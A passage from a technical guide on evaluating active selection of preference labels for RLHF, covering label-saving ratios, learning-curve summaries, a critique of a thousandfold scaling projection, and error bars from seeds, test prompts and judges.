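On reviews, the combined strategy reaches 0.92 with 768 labels, while random selection never gets above 0.88. Random selection would need more than 768 labels to reach 0.92, so the results show only that the ratio there is above 1. At 0.89, which the combined strategy reaches with 512 labels, the ratio is above 1.5. These lower bounds get weaker at higher targets because the combined strategy needs more labels to reach them.

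A team could try to extend the random curve by extrapolation. If the win rate keeps rising as it did from 512 to 768 labels, the estimated ratio at 0.92 depends on what "keeps rising" means (own arithmetic):

| What stays constant for random selection | Labels to reach 0.92 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained per label | 1,024 | 1.33 |
| Points gained per doubling of labels | 1,152 | 1.50 |
| Log-odds gained per doubling of labels | about 1,330 | 1.73 |

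If random selection levels off at 0.91, it will never reach 0.92, however many labels it gets. It is better to report the bound ("more than 1.5 at a win rate of 0.89") along with the four-point gap at 768 labels, or to test random selection with more labels. A run with 1,536 labels would show whether the saving at 0.92 is at least twofold.

The tenfold saving in the Google DeepMind study is a lower bound, because the offline arm had not caught up when the training prompts ran out.

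The active arm can also be the one that fails to reach the target. In Oh and colleagues' test with Qwen2.5 and GPT-5 labels, active selection finished nearly six points behind random selection. It would need more labels to reach random selection's final win rate, if it ever did, so the ratio at that target is below 1. Leaving such cases out when averaging ratios over several tasks makes the method look better than it is.

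### Other ways to summarize the curves

*The Speed-up Factor* (Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag, 2026) reviews active learning research published from 2017 to 2024. Of the 306 papers that tested a selection method, 271 plotted a learning curve and 169 compared quality at the final budget. Only 26 compared the number of labels needed for a given quality. Most papers that claim to save labels therefore leave readers to estimate the saving from a plot.

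Quality at a fixed budget is the easiest summary to understand and suits a team whose budget is already set. But the gain depends on the budget. On reviews, the margin rule leads random selection by six points at 256 labels and by two at 768. Kath and colleagues point out that such gaps tend to shrink late in a run, as all the methods approach the same quality.

The area under the curve summarizes quality across all the budgets tested. Desreumaux and Lemaire (2020), in *Learning active learning at the crossroads?*, call it the de facto standard in active learning, though not a perfect one. Dividing the area by the width of the budget range gives an arm's average quality. From 128 to 768 labels on reviews, the average win rate is 85.1% for the combined strategy and 80.7% for random selection (own arithmetic).

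A small difference in the area under the budget curve can correspond to a large saving in labels. Desreumaux and Lemaire compared random selection with an uncertainty rule on 20 classification datasets, using up to 250 labels. With a random forest as the classifier, the average area was 87.1 out of 100 for random selection and 88.5 for the uncertainty rule. But the uncertainty rule averaged 88.07% accuracy with 64 labels, while random selection averaged 88.08% with 128, so the uncertainty rule reached about the same accuracy with half the labels.

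The area also depends on where the run stops. Suppose the two review arms had equal win rates from 768 labels on, and the team continued to 6,528 labels, making the range ten times as wide. The combined strategy's advantage in average win rate would fall from 4.4 points to 0.44, even though the early saving would be the same.

The vertical scale matters too. In this invented example, two strategies have win rates measured at three equally spaced budgets:

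| | 1,000 labels | 2,000 labels | 3,000 labels | Average over the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A, win rate | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.770 |
| Strategy B, win rate | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.750 |
| Strategy A, log-odds | 0.41 | 1.39 | 1.99 | 1.29 |
| Strategy B, log-odds | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.94 | 1.34 |

Strategy A has the larger area under the curve when the vertical axis shows win rate, but strategy B does when the axis shows log-odds, because the log-odds scale gives more weight to B's late improvement from 0.75 to 0.95.

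The label-saving ratio doesn't have this problem, because an increasing rescaling of the quality score doesn't change the budget at which an arm reaches a given quality. It can only change the interpolation between measured budgets. Interpolating in log-odds changes the combined strategy's label count on reviews from 480 to 473, and the ratio from 1.60 to 1.62.

Kath and colleagues propose the speed-up factor, which combines the whole curve into a single ratio. It is the inverse of the label-saving ratio, so a speed-up factor of 0.25 means a fourfold saving. To estimate it, they fit every method with a curve such as

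$$\hat p(x) = a_\infty\left(1 - e^{\,a_0 - x/b}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the number of labels added after the start, $a_\infty$ is the quality ceiling, and $a_0$ sets the starting quality. All methods share $a_\infty$ and $a_0$, but each has its own $b$, which sets how slowly the method learns. If $b$ is 600 for random selection and 150 for the active method, the active method needs a quarter as many added labels as random selection to reach any given quality, and the speed-up factor is 150 ÷ 600 = 0.25.

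This assumes the ratio is constant along the whole curve. Kath and colleagues support the assumption with a small synthetic classification problem, in which the ratio was roughly constant in the middle of the run. They also report that, in tests with seven selection methods on four datasets, the speed-up factor changed less with the stopping point than other summaries did.

The speed-up factor is less suited to preference training. It is based on the assumption that all methods end at the same quality because they eventually label the whole pool. In online collection, the policy keeps generating new responses, so the pool never runs out and the methods may level off at different win rates. The factor may not be constant either. On reviews, it rises from 1.24 to 1.60 for the combined strategy, although noise could explain some of the increase.

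Whether the ratio rises or falls from one target to the next can depend on whether the team counts the starting labels. The margin rule's first 128 labels amount to a random sample. With them included, its ratios at the three review targets are 1.27, 1.43 and 1.29. If we leave them out, as Kath and colleagues do with shared starting labels, the ratios are 1.75, 1.67 and 1.36 (own arithmetic). A team that starts without labels has to buy those 128, so the ratios that include them are the right ones for its budget.

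For a label-saving claim, the most useful summary is a ratio and a gain, with the target and the budget chosen in advance. McEwen and colleagues recommend publishing the paired curves as well, so readers can calculate whichever summary they prefer.

### How quality grows with more preference data

The slope of the baseline's curve affects all these summaries, but there is little evidence on how steep it usually is. In the experiment by Muldrew and colleagues, random selection gained about 0.50 in log-odds per doubling of labels on the review task and 0.10 on the summary task (own arithmetic), a fivefold difference. Both tasks used the same labeler and number of seeds but different models and references, so the difference may not come from the tasks alone.

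*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) is the study most often associated with a plateau. It trained a 9-billion-parameter GLM model by reinforcement learning on more than 200,000 prompts and evaluated checkpoints during training. The reward model's scores kept rising, but results on math and coding tests improved quickly at first and then barely moved. The learning rate was constant, so a falling schedule didn't distort the comparison between checkpoints, though lowering the rate at the end might have improved each of them.

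Asghari and colleagues cite this study as evidence that RLHF gains little even from a substantial increase in preference data. But the 200,000 prompts were for policy training, where an already trained reward model scores the responses without new preference labels. The plateau therefore shows the limits of training longer against one reward model, not the effect of adding labels.

In a separate experiment with more encouraging results, Hou and colleagues varied the reward model's training data, using up to 11,000 math questions with up to 40 solutions each. With more data, the reward model got better at picking the best of several answers, and adding questions helped more than adding solutions to the same questions. The experiment covered only math, where labels can record whether an answer is correct, and didn't test whether policies trained on the better reward models also improved.

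*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also reports that overall performance fell when the share of newly collected training data was raised from 10% to 20% or 50%, and attributes the drop to a shortage of high-quality prompts. That experiment, too, added prompts for policy training rather than preference labels.

In 2026, Asghari and colleagues described their work as the first systematic study of how RLHF performance depends on the amount of human data, although a simulator supplied the choices. In their results, offline RLHF keeps improving up to 200,000 labels, but much more slowly than the online methods. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that reward models need about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, which suggests that some curves also start flat. A curve that is flat at both ends and steep in between can't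 be projected reliably from a few points in the steep part.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues nevertheless project their curves far beyond the data. They expect their online-active method with one million labels to match offline RLHF with one billion. The projection uses a curve with two parameters, fitted separately to each method:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

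Here $w$ is the win rate against the starting model and $n$ is the number of labels. At $n = a$, the win rate is 0.5. As $n$ grows, the win rate approaches 1, and $b$ sets how quickly. If $b$ is 0.1, doubling the labels removes about 7% of the remaining losses. The formula can't hold for very small $n$, since it gives win rates below 0.5 and eventually below zero.

To find how many labels $m$ the offline baseline needs to match the active method with $n$, set the two win rates equal. The 1 and the 0.5 cancel, which leaves

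$$\left(\frac{m}{a_{\text{off}}}\right)^{-b_{\text{off}}} = \left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{act}}}\right)^{-b_{\text{act}}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = a_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{act}}}\right)^{k}, \qquad k = \frac{b_{\text{act}}}{b_{\text{off}}}$$

The baseline's matching budget $m$ is therefore proportional to $n^k$, and the gain $m/n$ is proportional to $n^{k-1}$. If the two methods have the same exponent $b$, then $k = 1$ and the gain is constant, as the speed-up factor requires. The projected gain grows only because the active method's fitted exponent is larger than the baseline's.

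Asghari and colleagues don't give their fitted values in the text, but the two gains they state are enough to calculate $k$. From 20,000 labels to one million, $n$ grows 50-fold and the gain grows 100-fold, from 10 to 1,000. So $50^{k-1} = 100$, which gives $k \approx 2.18$. The table keeps the tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and changes only $k$ (own arithmetic):

| $k$ | Gain at 200,000 labels | Gain at 1 million labels |
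|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.8 | 63 | 230 |
| 2.18 | 150 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 320 | 3,500 |

Small errors in the fit can produce these differences. If the fitted active exponent is right, $k$ is 1.8 when the true offline exponent is 21% higher than the fitted one, and 2.5 when it is 13% lower. The projection also extrapolates furthest on the offline exponent, from 200,000 labels to one billion. The study gives no uncertainty interval for the projected gain.

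Both curves also have a fixed ceiling of 1, which means that with enough labels the simulator would prefer the trained policy with near certainty on every prompt. That is unlikely, because some prompts ask for a single word, and the starting model may already answer them as well as possible. If this is true of 10% of the prompts, the win rate on them can't exceed 0.5, and the overall ceiling is at most 0.95. One could instead estimate the ceiling from the data, as *To Label or Not to Label* (2025) does with a learning-curve model for active learning.

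The most important question is whether the two methods have the same ceiling. In the next table, both have a win rate of 0.75 at the tenfold comparison, where the active method gains 3.8 points per doubling of labels and the offline method gains 1.7. These values are invented, but they give the same $k$ of 2.18 when both ceilings are 1. The other rows change only the ceilings (own arithmetic).

| Ceiling, active | Ceiling, offline | Active win rate at 1 million labels | Labels offline needs to match it | Gain |
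|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.84 | 15 million | 15 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.89 | can't match it | no finite value |

Lowering both ceilings leaves the gain unchanged here. Lowering only the active method's ceiling cuts the gain to 15-fold, and lowering only the offline ceiling means the baseline never catches up. The last case is plausible because the offline reward model learns only from the starting model's responses and may become unreliable as the policy moves away from them. If so, one billion labels is an underestimate, and "1,000-fold" misdescribes the difference. The online method could also level off early, perhaps because a 9-billion-parameter policy can't satisfy the much larger simulator any better. The published text rules out neither possibility.

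The projection can be checked with far fewer than a billion labels. Offline RLHF trained on two million labels should match the active method at about 58,000 if $k = 2.18$, or at 200,000 if the saving stays at tenfold (own arithmetic). The active curve already covers both budgets, so the test needs only a longer offline run, with two million simulated choices and enough prompts to produce them.

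## Estimating the uncertainty from seeds, prompts and judges

A label-saving ratio comes from a few training runs scored on a limited set of prompts, so a team that repeated the whole experiment would get a different number. Error bars estimate the size of that difference, but they cover only what the team allowed to vary.

| Source of variation | Do more seeds reduce it? | Do more test prompts reduce it? |
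|---|---|---|
| Which pairs the strategy selects | Yes | No |
| Training randomness, such as the order of the batches | Yes | No |
| Labeler noise | Yes, if each seed gets fresh labels | No |
| Choice of test prompts | Not if every run uses the same ones | Yes |
| The judge's random errors | Yes | Yes |
| The judge's consistent preferences | No | No |

A team can also leave out a source of uncertainty by accident. Oh and colleagues used the same pool of 10,000 training prompts for every seed, so the spread between their seeds doesn't show how much the results depend on that pool. Running more seeds with the same pool wouldn't show it either.

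### The error from test prompts

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger set that the team could have used. If a judge gives one vote on each of $N$ prompts and the win rate is $p$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

A win rate of 0.55 on 1,000 votes has a standard error of 0.016. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, or 0.52 to 0.58, which is wider than many of the gains in this literature.

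The formula applies only to votes. When a judge returns probabilities, as in the Google DeepMind study, the standard error is the standard deviation of those probabilities divided by $\sqrt{N}$. For a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error on 1,000 prompts is 0.008, half of what the vote formula gives.

Votes on the same prompt also aren't independent. If a judge sees 500 pairs in both orders, the team has 1,000 votes but only 500 prompts. The formula gives a standard error of 0.016 for 1,000 votes, but if the two orders always agree, the true figure is 0.022. Miller measured this effect on a math test that repeats each question in several languages, where the correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one. Machine-translated sets such as m-Arena-Hard also repeat each prompt in several languages. The team can correct for this by averaging all the votes on each prompt, then calculating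 the standard error across prompts.

To plan a test, a team needs the number of prompts that would reveal a gap of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap $\delta$ at the 5% significance level, the usual formula is

$$N = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{V}{\delta^2} \approx 7.85\,\frac{V}{\delta^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the comparison for a single prompt. For a direct comparison, $V$ is about 0.25. For two win rates measured on separate prompts, it is $p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)$. The table applies this to the two policies from the win-rate section with Bradley-Terry scores of 1.0 and 1.3 (own arithmetic).

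| Comparison | Win rates | Gap | Prompts needed | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly with each other | 0.574 against 0.5 | 7.4 points | about 350 | about 350 |
| Each with a reference at 0 | 0.731 and 0.786 | 5.5 points | about 950 per policy | about 1,900 |
| Each with a reference at –2 | 0.953 and 0.964 | 1.2 points | about 4,400 per policy | about 8,900 |

Against the weak reference, the team needs 25 times as many judgments to detect the same difference in quality.

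### Pairing the arms on shared prompts

The last two rows assume that the policies answer different prompts. If they answer the same ones, the team can subtract their results prompt by prompt, and the variance of the gap becomes

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

The covariance is positive when both arms tend to win on the same prompts, perhaps because the reference response to those prompts is poor. Suppose the active arm wins 590 of 1,000 comparisons with the reference and the random arm wins 550 (invented numbers):

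| | Random arm wins | Random arm loses |
|---|---|---|
| Active arm wins | 445 | 145 |
| Active arm loses | 105 | 305 |

The four-point gap comes entirely from the 250 prompts on which the outcomes differ. Treating the two win rates as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points and an interval from –0.3 to 8.3, which includes zero. The paired calculation gives a standard error of 1.6 points and an interval from 0.9 to 7.1. Both calculations use the same judgments, so pairing adds precision without requiring more of them. The arms' separate error bars can therefore overlap even when the paired interval excludes zero.

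*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared over 100,000 pairs of models on benchmarks with right and wrong answers. The paired variance was usually close to the variance of one model's score, which is about half of what an unpaired test assumes for two similar models. The invented data in the table above follow the same pattern, but a team should calculate the covariance from its own verdicts because win rates may behave differently.

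Wang also distinguishes between noise from the choice of test questions and noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question. In paired comparisons, the noise from the answers was usually larger. A team can reduce it by generating several responses to each prompt and averaging the verdicts. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, combining pairing with averaging cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

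However, if new prompts are available, it is better to spend judgments on them than on repeated responses to the same prompts. In an example from Miller, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Differences between questions then contribute 1/12 to the variance, and random variation in the answers contributes 1/6. With 2,000 judgments, one response to each of 2,000 prompts gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, while two responses to each of 1,000 prompts gives 1.3 (own arithmetic). Repeated responses are most useful with a fixed benchmark, where a team can't add prompts.

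Muldrew and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature at test time to reduce this noise, but Miller advises against doing so. In the same example, at a temperature of zero the model always succeeds on questions where its chance of success was above one half and always fails on those where it was below. The answers to each question no longer vary, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4. With one response per prompt, the total variance is the same as before, and averaging more responses can no longer reduce it. A low temperature is still the right choice if users will get responses at that temperature.

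### What more seeds add

So far, the calculations treat each arm as a single finished policy. A claim about a selection strategy is broader, because it should hold for the next policy that someone trains with it. If each arm has $S$ seeds and every run answers the same $N$ prompts, the variance of the gap between the arms' averages is roughly

$$\text{Var}(\text{gap}) \approx \frac{2\tau^2}{S} + \frac{\omega^2}{N} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{SN}$$

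Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of an arm's true win rate from seed to seed, $\omega^2$ is how much the gap between the arms varies across prompts, and $\sigma^2$ is the remaining noise in a single verdict. The first term doesn't contain $N$, and the second doesn't contain $S$. With $\tau = 0.03$, $\omega^2 = 0.05$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.2$, the standard errors are as follows (own arithmetic):

| Seeds per arm | Test prompts | Standard error of the gap |
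|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 4,000 | 2.5 points |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1.5 points |

Quadrupling the prompts barely reduces the standard error in this case, because most of the error comes from having only three seeds. But with 1,000 prompts, the standard error can't fall below 0.7 points, however many seeds are used.

The same power formula gives the number of seeds a test needs. If measured win rates have a standard deviation of 0.03 between seeds, detecting a two-point gap takes about $7.85 \times 2 \times 0.03^2 / 0.02^2 \approx 36$ seeds per arm, and a five-point gap takes about 6. The formula gives a slight underestimate for so few runs, and an exact calculation for the five-point gap gives 7. With three seeds per arm, the test is likely to detect only gaps of about nine points or more.

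Two results from Oh and colleagues, with three seeds per arm, show how much the spread matters. I calculated the $t$ value by dividing the gap by its standard error.

| Setting | Random | Active | Gap | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma 2B | 0.549 ± 0.199 | 0.759 ± 0.202 | 21.0 points | 1.3 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.547 ± 0.001 | 0.490 ± 0.009 | –5.7 points | 11 |

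With three runs per arm and similar spreads, $t$ has to exceed about 2.8 to be significant at the 5% level. The 21-point advantage for active selection falls below that threshold and could easily be luck. Its 95% interval runs from –24 to +66 points. The much smaller advantage for random selection in the second row is significant, because its $t$ of 11 is well above the threshold of about 4.2 for that row. That threshold is higher because the two arms' spreads differ so much.

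A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate. If the runs follow a normal distribution, the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one, so the 0.001 is probably this small partly by chance. Using 0.009 for both arms lowers $t$ to about 8, which doesn't change the conclusion.

The value of 11 also leaves out the error from test prompts. If every run answered the same prompts, a set that happened to suit random selection would favor it in all three seeds, and the results would agree closely. With 500 test prompts and $\omega^2 = 0.05$, the standard error from the prompts would be 1.0 point. Combined with the 0.5 from the seeds, this would give a total standard error of 1.1. The gap would then be about five standard errors instead of eleven, which is still convincing.

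Budget curves have the same weakness. Wang points out that every checkpoint on a training curve is scored on the same questions, so the curve's jitter doesn't include noise from the choice of questions. Two curves can stay apart at every budget simply because the test prompts suit one of the methods.

### Standard deviations and standard errors

The ± sign means different things in the two main active-selection studies. Oh and colleagues use it for standard deviations, which describe how much single runs differ, while Muldrew and colleagues use it for standard errors, which describe how precise the average is. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of seeds, so unlike the standard deviation, it shrinks as a team adds seeds.

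On summaries with 512 labels, Muldrew and colleagues report ±0.012 for random selection. Oh and colleagues report ±0.027 for random selection in their UltraFeedback test with GPT-5-mini. The first figure is a standard error over nine seeds, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.036 (own arithmetic). The second is already a standard deviation, so the runs by Muldrew and colleagues were more variable, although their reported figure is less than half as large.

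An author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to state which of the two they report and what variation it covers. In Muldrew and colleagues' summary task, for example, the error bars cover very little of the variation between prompts. Each evaluation used 1,024 of the 1,159 test posts, so the evaluations for any two seeds had at least 889 posts in common (own arithmetic).

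Converting back to standard deviations can also show whether a team needs more seeds or more prompts. On movie reviews with 768 labels, random selection has a standard deviation of 0.012 between seeds. A win rate of 0.88 on 1,024 votes has a standard error of 0.010, so noise in the votes could explain most of the spread between seeds. On summaries, the standard deviation is 0.036 and the standard error from the votes is at most 0.016, so most of the spread probably comes from training and selection (own arithmetic).

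### When one run collapses

The checklist also warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. Oh and colleagues report a win rate of 0.737 ± 0.387 for random selection with Llama 3.2 3B and DeBERTa labels. The upper end is 1.12, which suggests that the three runs are not spread evenly around their average.

If two of the random-selection runs had the same win rate and the third was much lower, the average and standard deviation imply win rates of 0.96, 0.96 and 0.29 (own arithmetic). Active selection had 0.965 ± 0.003. Random selection is 23 points worse on average, but two of its three runs may have been as good as the active ones while the third collapsed. The same calculation for Gemma 2B with DeBERTa labels gives 0.98, 0.98 and 0.42 for random selection, against an average of 0.974 for active selection.

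Readers shouldn't have to reconstruct the individual runs from an average and a standard deviation, and often they can't. For Gemma 2B with Beaver labels, 0.549 ± 0.199 fits two runs at 0.66 and one at 0.32, but it also fits two at 0.43 and one at 0.78. Printing all three results takes hardly any more space.

With separate results for each seed, a team can report how often training collapsed and how good the other runs were. These two claims need different amounts of evidence. If none of three runs collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 63%. Distinguishing a collapse rate of 30% from one of 5% would take about 32 runs per arm (own arithmetic). Three seeds per setting are therefore too few to show whether active selection makes collapses rarer in any one model.

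*Towards Comparable Active Learning* (Werner, Burchert and Schmidt-Thieme, 2023) proposes reporting the median to limit the influence of outliers. In the Llama example, though, the median of three seeds would be 0.96, which would hide the collapse. A team choosing a strategy for a single expensive run would want to know about that collapse.

### Separate random streams

Giving both arms the same seed doesn't guarantee that they train under the same random conditions. Most training libraries draw all their random numbers from one sequence. If the active arm uses extra numbers to generate its candidate responses, every later random choice changes, including the order of the prompts and which parts of the network are switched off by dropout during training.

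Werner and colleagues solve this with three separate random number generators: one for the selection strategy, one for splitting the data and forming batches, and one for the model's starting parameters and dropout. An extra draw by the strategy therefore doesn't change the data order or the model. In preference training, sampling responses and simulating noisy labels need their own generators too. When replaying stored pairs, a team can also tie each random draw to its pair, so that both arms get the same label if they select the same pair.

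Separate streams make it possible to compare the arms seed by seed. Suppose three seeds give the following win rates (invented numbers):

| Seed | Random | Active | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.535 | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.580 | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 0.580 | 0.600 | 2.0 points |

An unpaired test on the six runs gives a $t$ of 0.8 for the gap of 2.2 points. Pairing the runs by seed gives a $t$ of 4.9, above the threshold of 4.3 for three pairs. Pairing helps only if a seed that is good for one arm is also good for the other. Two arms that select different preference pairs may soon have little in common, so a team should check the correlation between their scores across seeds before relying on pairing.

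Separate streams can also show where the variation comes from. For example, we can compare the spread of five runs that differ only in the training stream with the spread of five that differ only in the selection stream. Fixing some streams for the whole study would make the error bars smaller, but the result might then hold only for that starting model or data order. Both benchmarks by Werner's group therefore let conditions vary and use many repetitions.

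### How many repetitions benchmarks needed

In their 2023 benchmark, Werner and colleagues ran one selection method 50 times on Splice, a small classification dataset, then drew subsets of those runs to imitate studies with fewer repetitions. With fewer than ten runs, results varied widely depending on which runs were drawn. Outliers disappeared only with 42 or more runs, and the team recommends 50.

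That threshold is probably too high. If each subset contains no repeats, any two subsets of 42 runs from a pool of 50 share at least 34 of them, so their results have to be similar. The finding about small numbers is more reliable, because subsets of three or five runs overlap very little.

*A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* by Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024) tested 11 selection methods on image, text and tabular data. To see what a typical study would find, the researchers twice drew three of each method's 50 runs. On the Splice dataset, a clustering method called TypiClust had an average rank of 5.7 in the first draw and 10.0 in the second, where 1 is best. Random selection ranked 7.7 and 9.3. Two teams using three seeds each could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether TypiClust beats random selection. Several of the earlier benchmarks the paper lists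 used two to five repetitions.

The right number of repetitions depends on the spread between seeds and the size of the gap that matters, so fifty won't suit every study. These were also small classifiers, which take much less computing to train than language models. But with a simulated labeler, many repetitions may cost less than expected. If each of Oh and colleagues' selection cycles produces 64 labels, 50 active runs of 10,000 labels would take about $1,200 of processor time at $3 an hour, before any evaluation (own arithmetic).

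### The judge as a source of error

Using more prompts averages out a judge's random mistakes, but not its consistent biases. Using several judges shows how much the result depends on any one of them.

Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on UltraFeedback with three models from the GPT-5 family, each serving as both labeler and judge. Random selection led by 5.7 points with GPT-5, 6.5 with GPT-5-mini and 4.3 with GPT-5-nano. But three related models are not a random sample of judges, so reporting each gap is clearer than calculating a standard error across them.

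Published error bars usually leave out variation from seeds, prompts and judges. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the correct standard errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large, and a gap of three reported standard errors may be fewer than two correct ones.

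The same paper uses a null test, which compares two samples from a single model to check that the method finds no difference. A label-saving study can run an equivalent test by comparing two groups of random-selection runs that differ only in their seeds. If the analysis often finds a significant gap between them, the error bars are too small.

### A bootstrap interval for the label-saving ratio

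The label-saving ratio depends on two curves and a target, so it has no simple formula for its standard error. Bootstrapping gets around this by recalculating the ratio on many resampled versions of the data. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed a version called the Multi-Bootstrap for experiments that vary both seeds and test examples. They used it with 25 copies of the language model BERT, which they had trained from different random starts. Adapted to the label-saving ratio, the procedure is:

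1. Save the verdict for every arm, seed, budget and test prompt. Fix the target win rate and the method of interpolation.
2. Draw seeds at random with replacement, as many as the experiment had. Each seed brings its whole curve. If the seeds are paired, use the same draw for both arms; otherwise draw separately for each.
3. Draw test prompts with replacement, and use the same draw for every run and budget.
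4. Recalculate both average curves from the drawn seeds and prompts, and find where each first reaches the target.
5. Divide the random arm's labels by the active arm's. If only the active arm reaches the target, record the ratio as infinite. If only the random arm does, record it as zero.
6. Repeat 10,000 times, sort the ratios, and take the values 2.5% from each end.

If more than 2.5% of the ratios are infinite, the interval has no upper limit, and the team should report only the lower limit, as in "at least 1.4". Deleting the infinite values would make the upper limit finite, but it would discard the draws in which the baseline did worst. In draws where neither arm reaches the target, the ratio is unknown. A cautious team counts it as zero when calculating the lower limit and as infinite when calculating the upper limit. If there are many such draws, the target was too high for the experiment.

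The averages and standard errors published by Muldrew and colleagues allow an approximate estimate of the uncertainty, which covers only the variation between seeds and treats the budgets as independent. On reviews, with a target win rate of 0.84, the combined strategy's ratio of 1.45 has an interval from roughly 1.3 to 1.65. With a target of 0.88, the ratio is 1.60, but random selection's final win rate is also 0.88, so it falls short of the target in about half the draws. The interval therefore has no upper limit, and the result is "at least 1.45" (own arithmetic).

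The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of seeds. With three, one draw in nine repeats a single seed three times, and the bootstrap underestimates the standard error from seeds by about 18%. If one of the three runs collapsed, 30% of the draws leave it out (own arithmetic). Sellam and colleagues prove their result only for simple averages such as accuracy, though they expect it to hold for other smooth measures. The label-saving ratio isn't smooth where a curve is nearly flat, so its interval is only approximate even with many seeds.

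### Choosing the best point on a curve

Comparing two arms at many budgets gives many chances to find a gap that is only noise. Suppose a team compares two equally good arms at ten budgets, and each gap has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the largest gap in favor of the active arm will average 2.3 points, and there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten gaps is significant at the 5% level (own arithmetic). Points on one curve are usually correlated, which lowers that chance but doesn't remove the problem. Choosing the target with the highest label-saving ratio exaggerates the savings for the same reason.

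Fixing one budget and one target in advance avoids this. A team that wants to test every budget can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Muldrew and colleagues compared three active strategies with random selection at four budgets on each task, so each of the 12 tests would need a $p$ value below 0.004. On reviews, the combined strategy's lead at 768 labels is about six standard errors, which easily meets this threshold. On summaries, the margin rule's lead at 512 labels has a $p$ value of about 0.02, which would be significant on its own but not after the correction (own arithmetic).

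The correction is also useful when a study covers many settings. Oh and colleagues make 27 comparisons, of which one or two should be significant by chance. Nine are significant, and random selection has the higher win rate in all nine. Three remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, assuming equal spreads in the two arms (own arithmetic). The comparisons share prompts and models, so they aren't fully independent, but chance is unlikely to explain nine significant results in the same direction.

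The other 18 don't show that the two strategies are equally good. For Qwen3 trained for harmlessness with Skywork labels, active selection led by 0.6 points, with an interval from –5 to +6 (own arithmetic), and a six-point gain could mean needing far fewer labels. To claim that selection makes no practical difference, a team should decide beforehand what gain would be too small to matter, perhaps two points, and then show that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero.

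Averaging the gap over all budgets replaces many tests with one, if the team also fixes the stopping point in advance. Werner and colleagues end the curve when a method reaches 99% of the accuracy it would have with all the labels, or when the best method has gained less than 2% over the last fifth of the run. Only the second condition would work in online collection, where the pool never runs out.

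To test the largest gap itself, a team can shuffle the arm labels among the runs many times and count how often the largest gap after shuffling is at least as big as the real one. Each run keeps its whole curve, so the test accounts for the correlation between budgets. With three seeds per arm, there are only 20 ways to assign the arm labels, so the smallest possible two-sided $p$ value is 0.10. Five seeds per arm give 252 ways and lower that minimum to 0.008.

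## Repeating the test on other datasets and models

Fifty seeds on movie reviews can show that a strategy saves labels on movie reviews. They can't show whether it will save labels on medical questions, because every seed uses the same prompts, base model and labeler. When a claim covers tasks that the team hasn't tried, differences between datasets add to the error. Leaving aside the error from test prompts, the variance of the average gap between the arms is

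$$\text{Var}(\text{average gap}) \approx \frac{\eta^2}{D} + \frac{2\tau^2}{DS}$$

Here $D$ is the number of datasets, $S$ is the number of seeds per arm on each, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the win rate between seeds, and $\eta$ is the standard deviation of the true gap between datasets. More seeds shrink only the second term. Suppose $\eta$ is 4 points and $\tau$ is 3. A team that can afford 60 runs could divide them up like this (own arithmetic):

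| Datasets | Seeds per arm on each | Standard error of the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4.1 points |
| 3 | 10 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 3 | 1.5 points |

If the strategy's true average advantage over random selection is 2 points, it will still do worse than random selection on about 31% of new datasets. Running thirty seeds on one dataset would measure the gap on that dataset to within about 0.8 points, but it would not show how often the strategy does worse on other datasets.

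### What to vary

At least six parts of the experiment can change how many labels a strategy saves:

| Part | Why the saving could change |
|---|---|
| Prompt source | A pool full of near-duplicates gives a strategy more to avoid |
| Base model | A stronger model may make fewer confident mistakes for a strategy to find |
| Training algorithm | Some losses learn more than others from pairs with a large quality gap |
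| Labeler | Noise affects close pairs and clear-cut pairs differently |
| Starting budget | With few starting labels the scores are unreliable, and with many there is less left to select |
| Labels per round | In a large round, the strategy picks many pairs using the same outdated scores |

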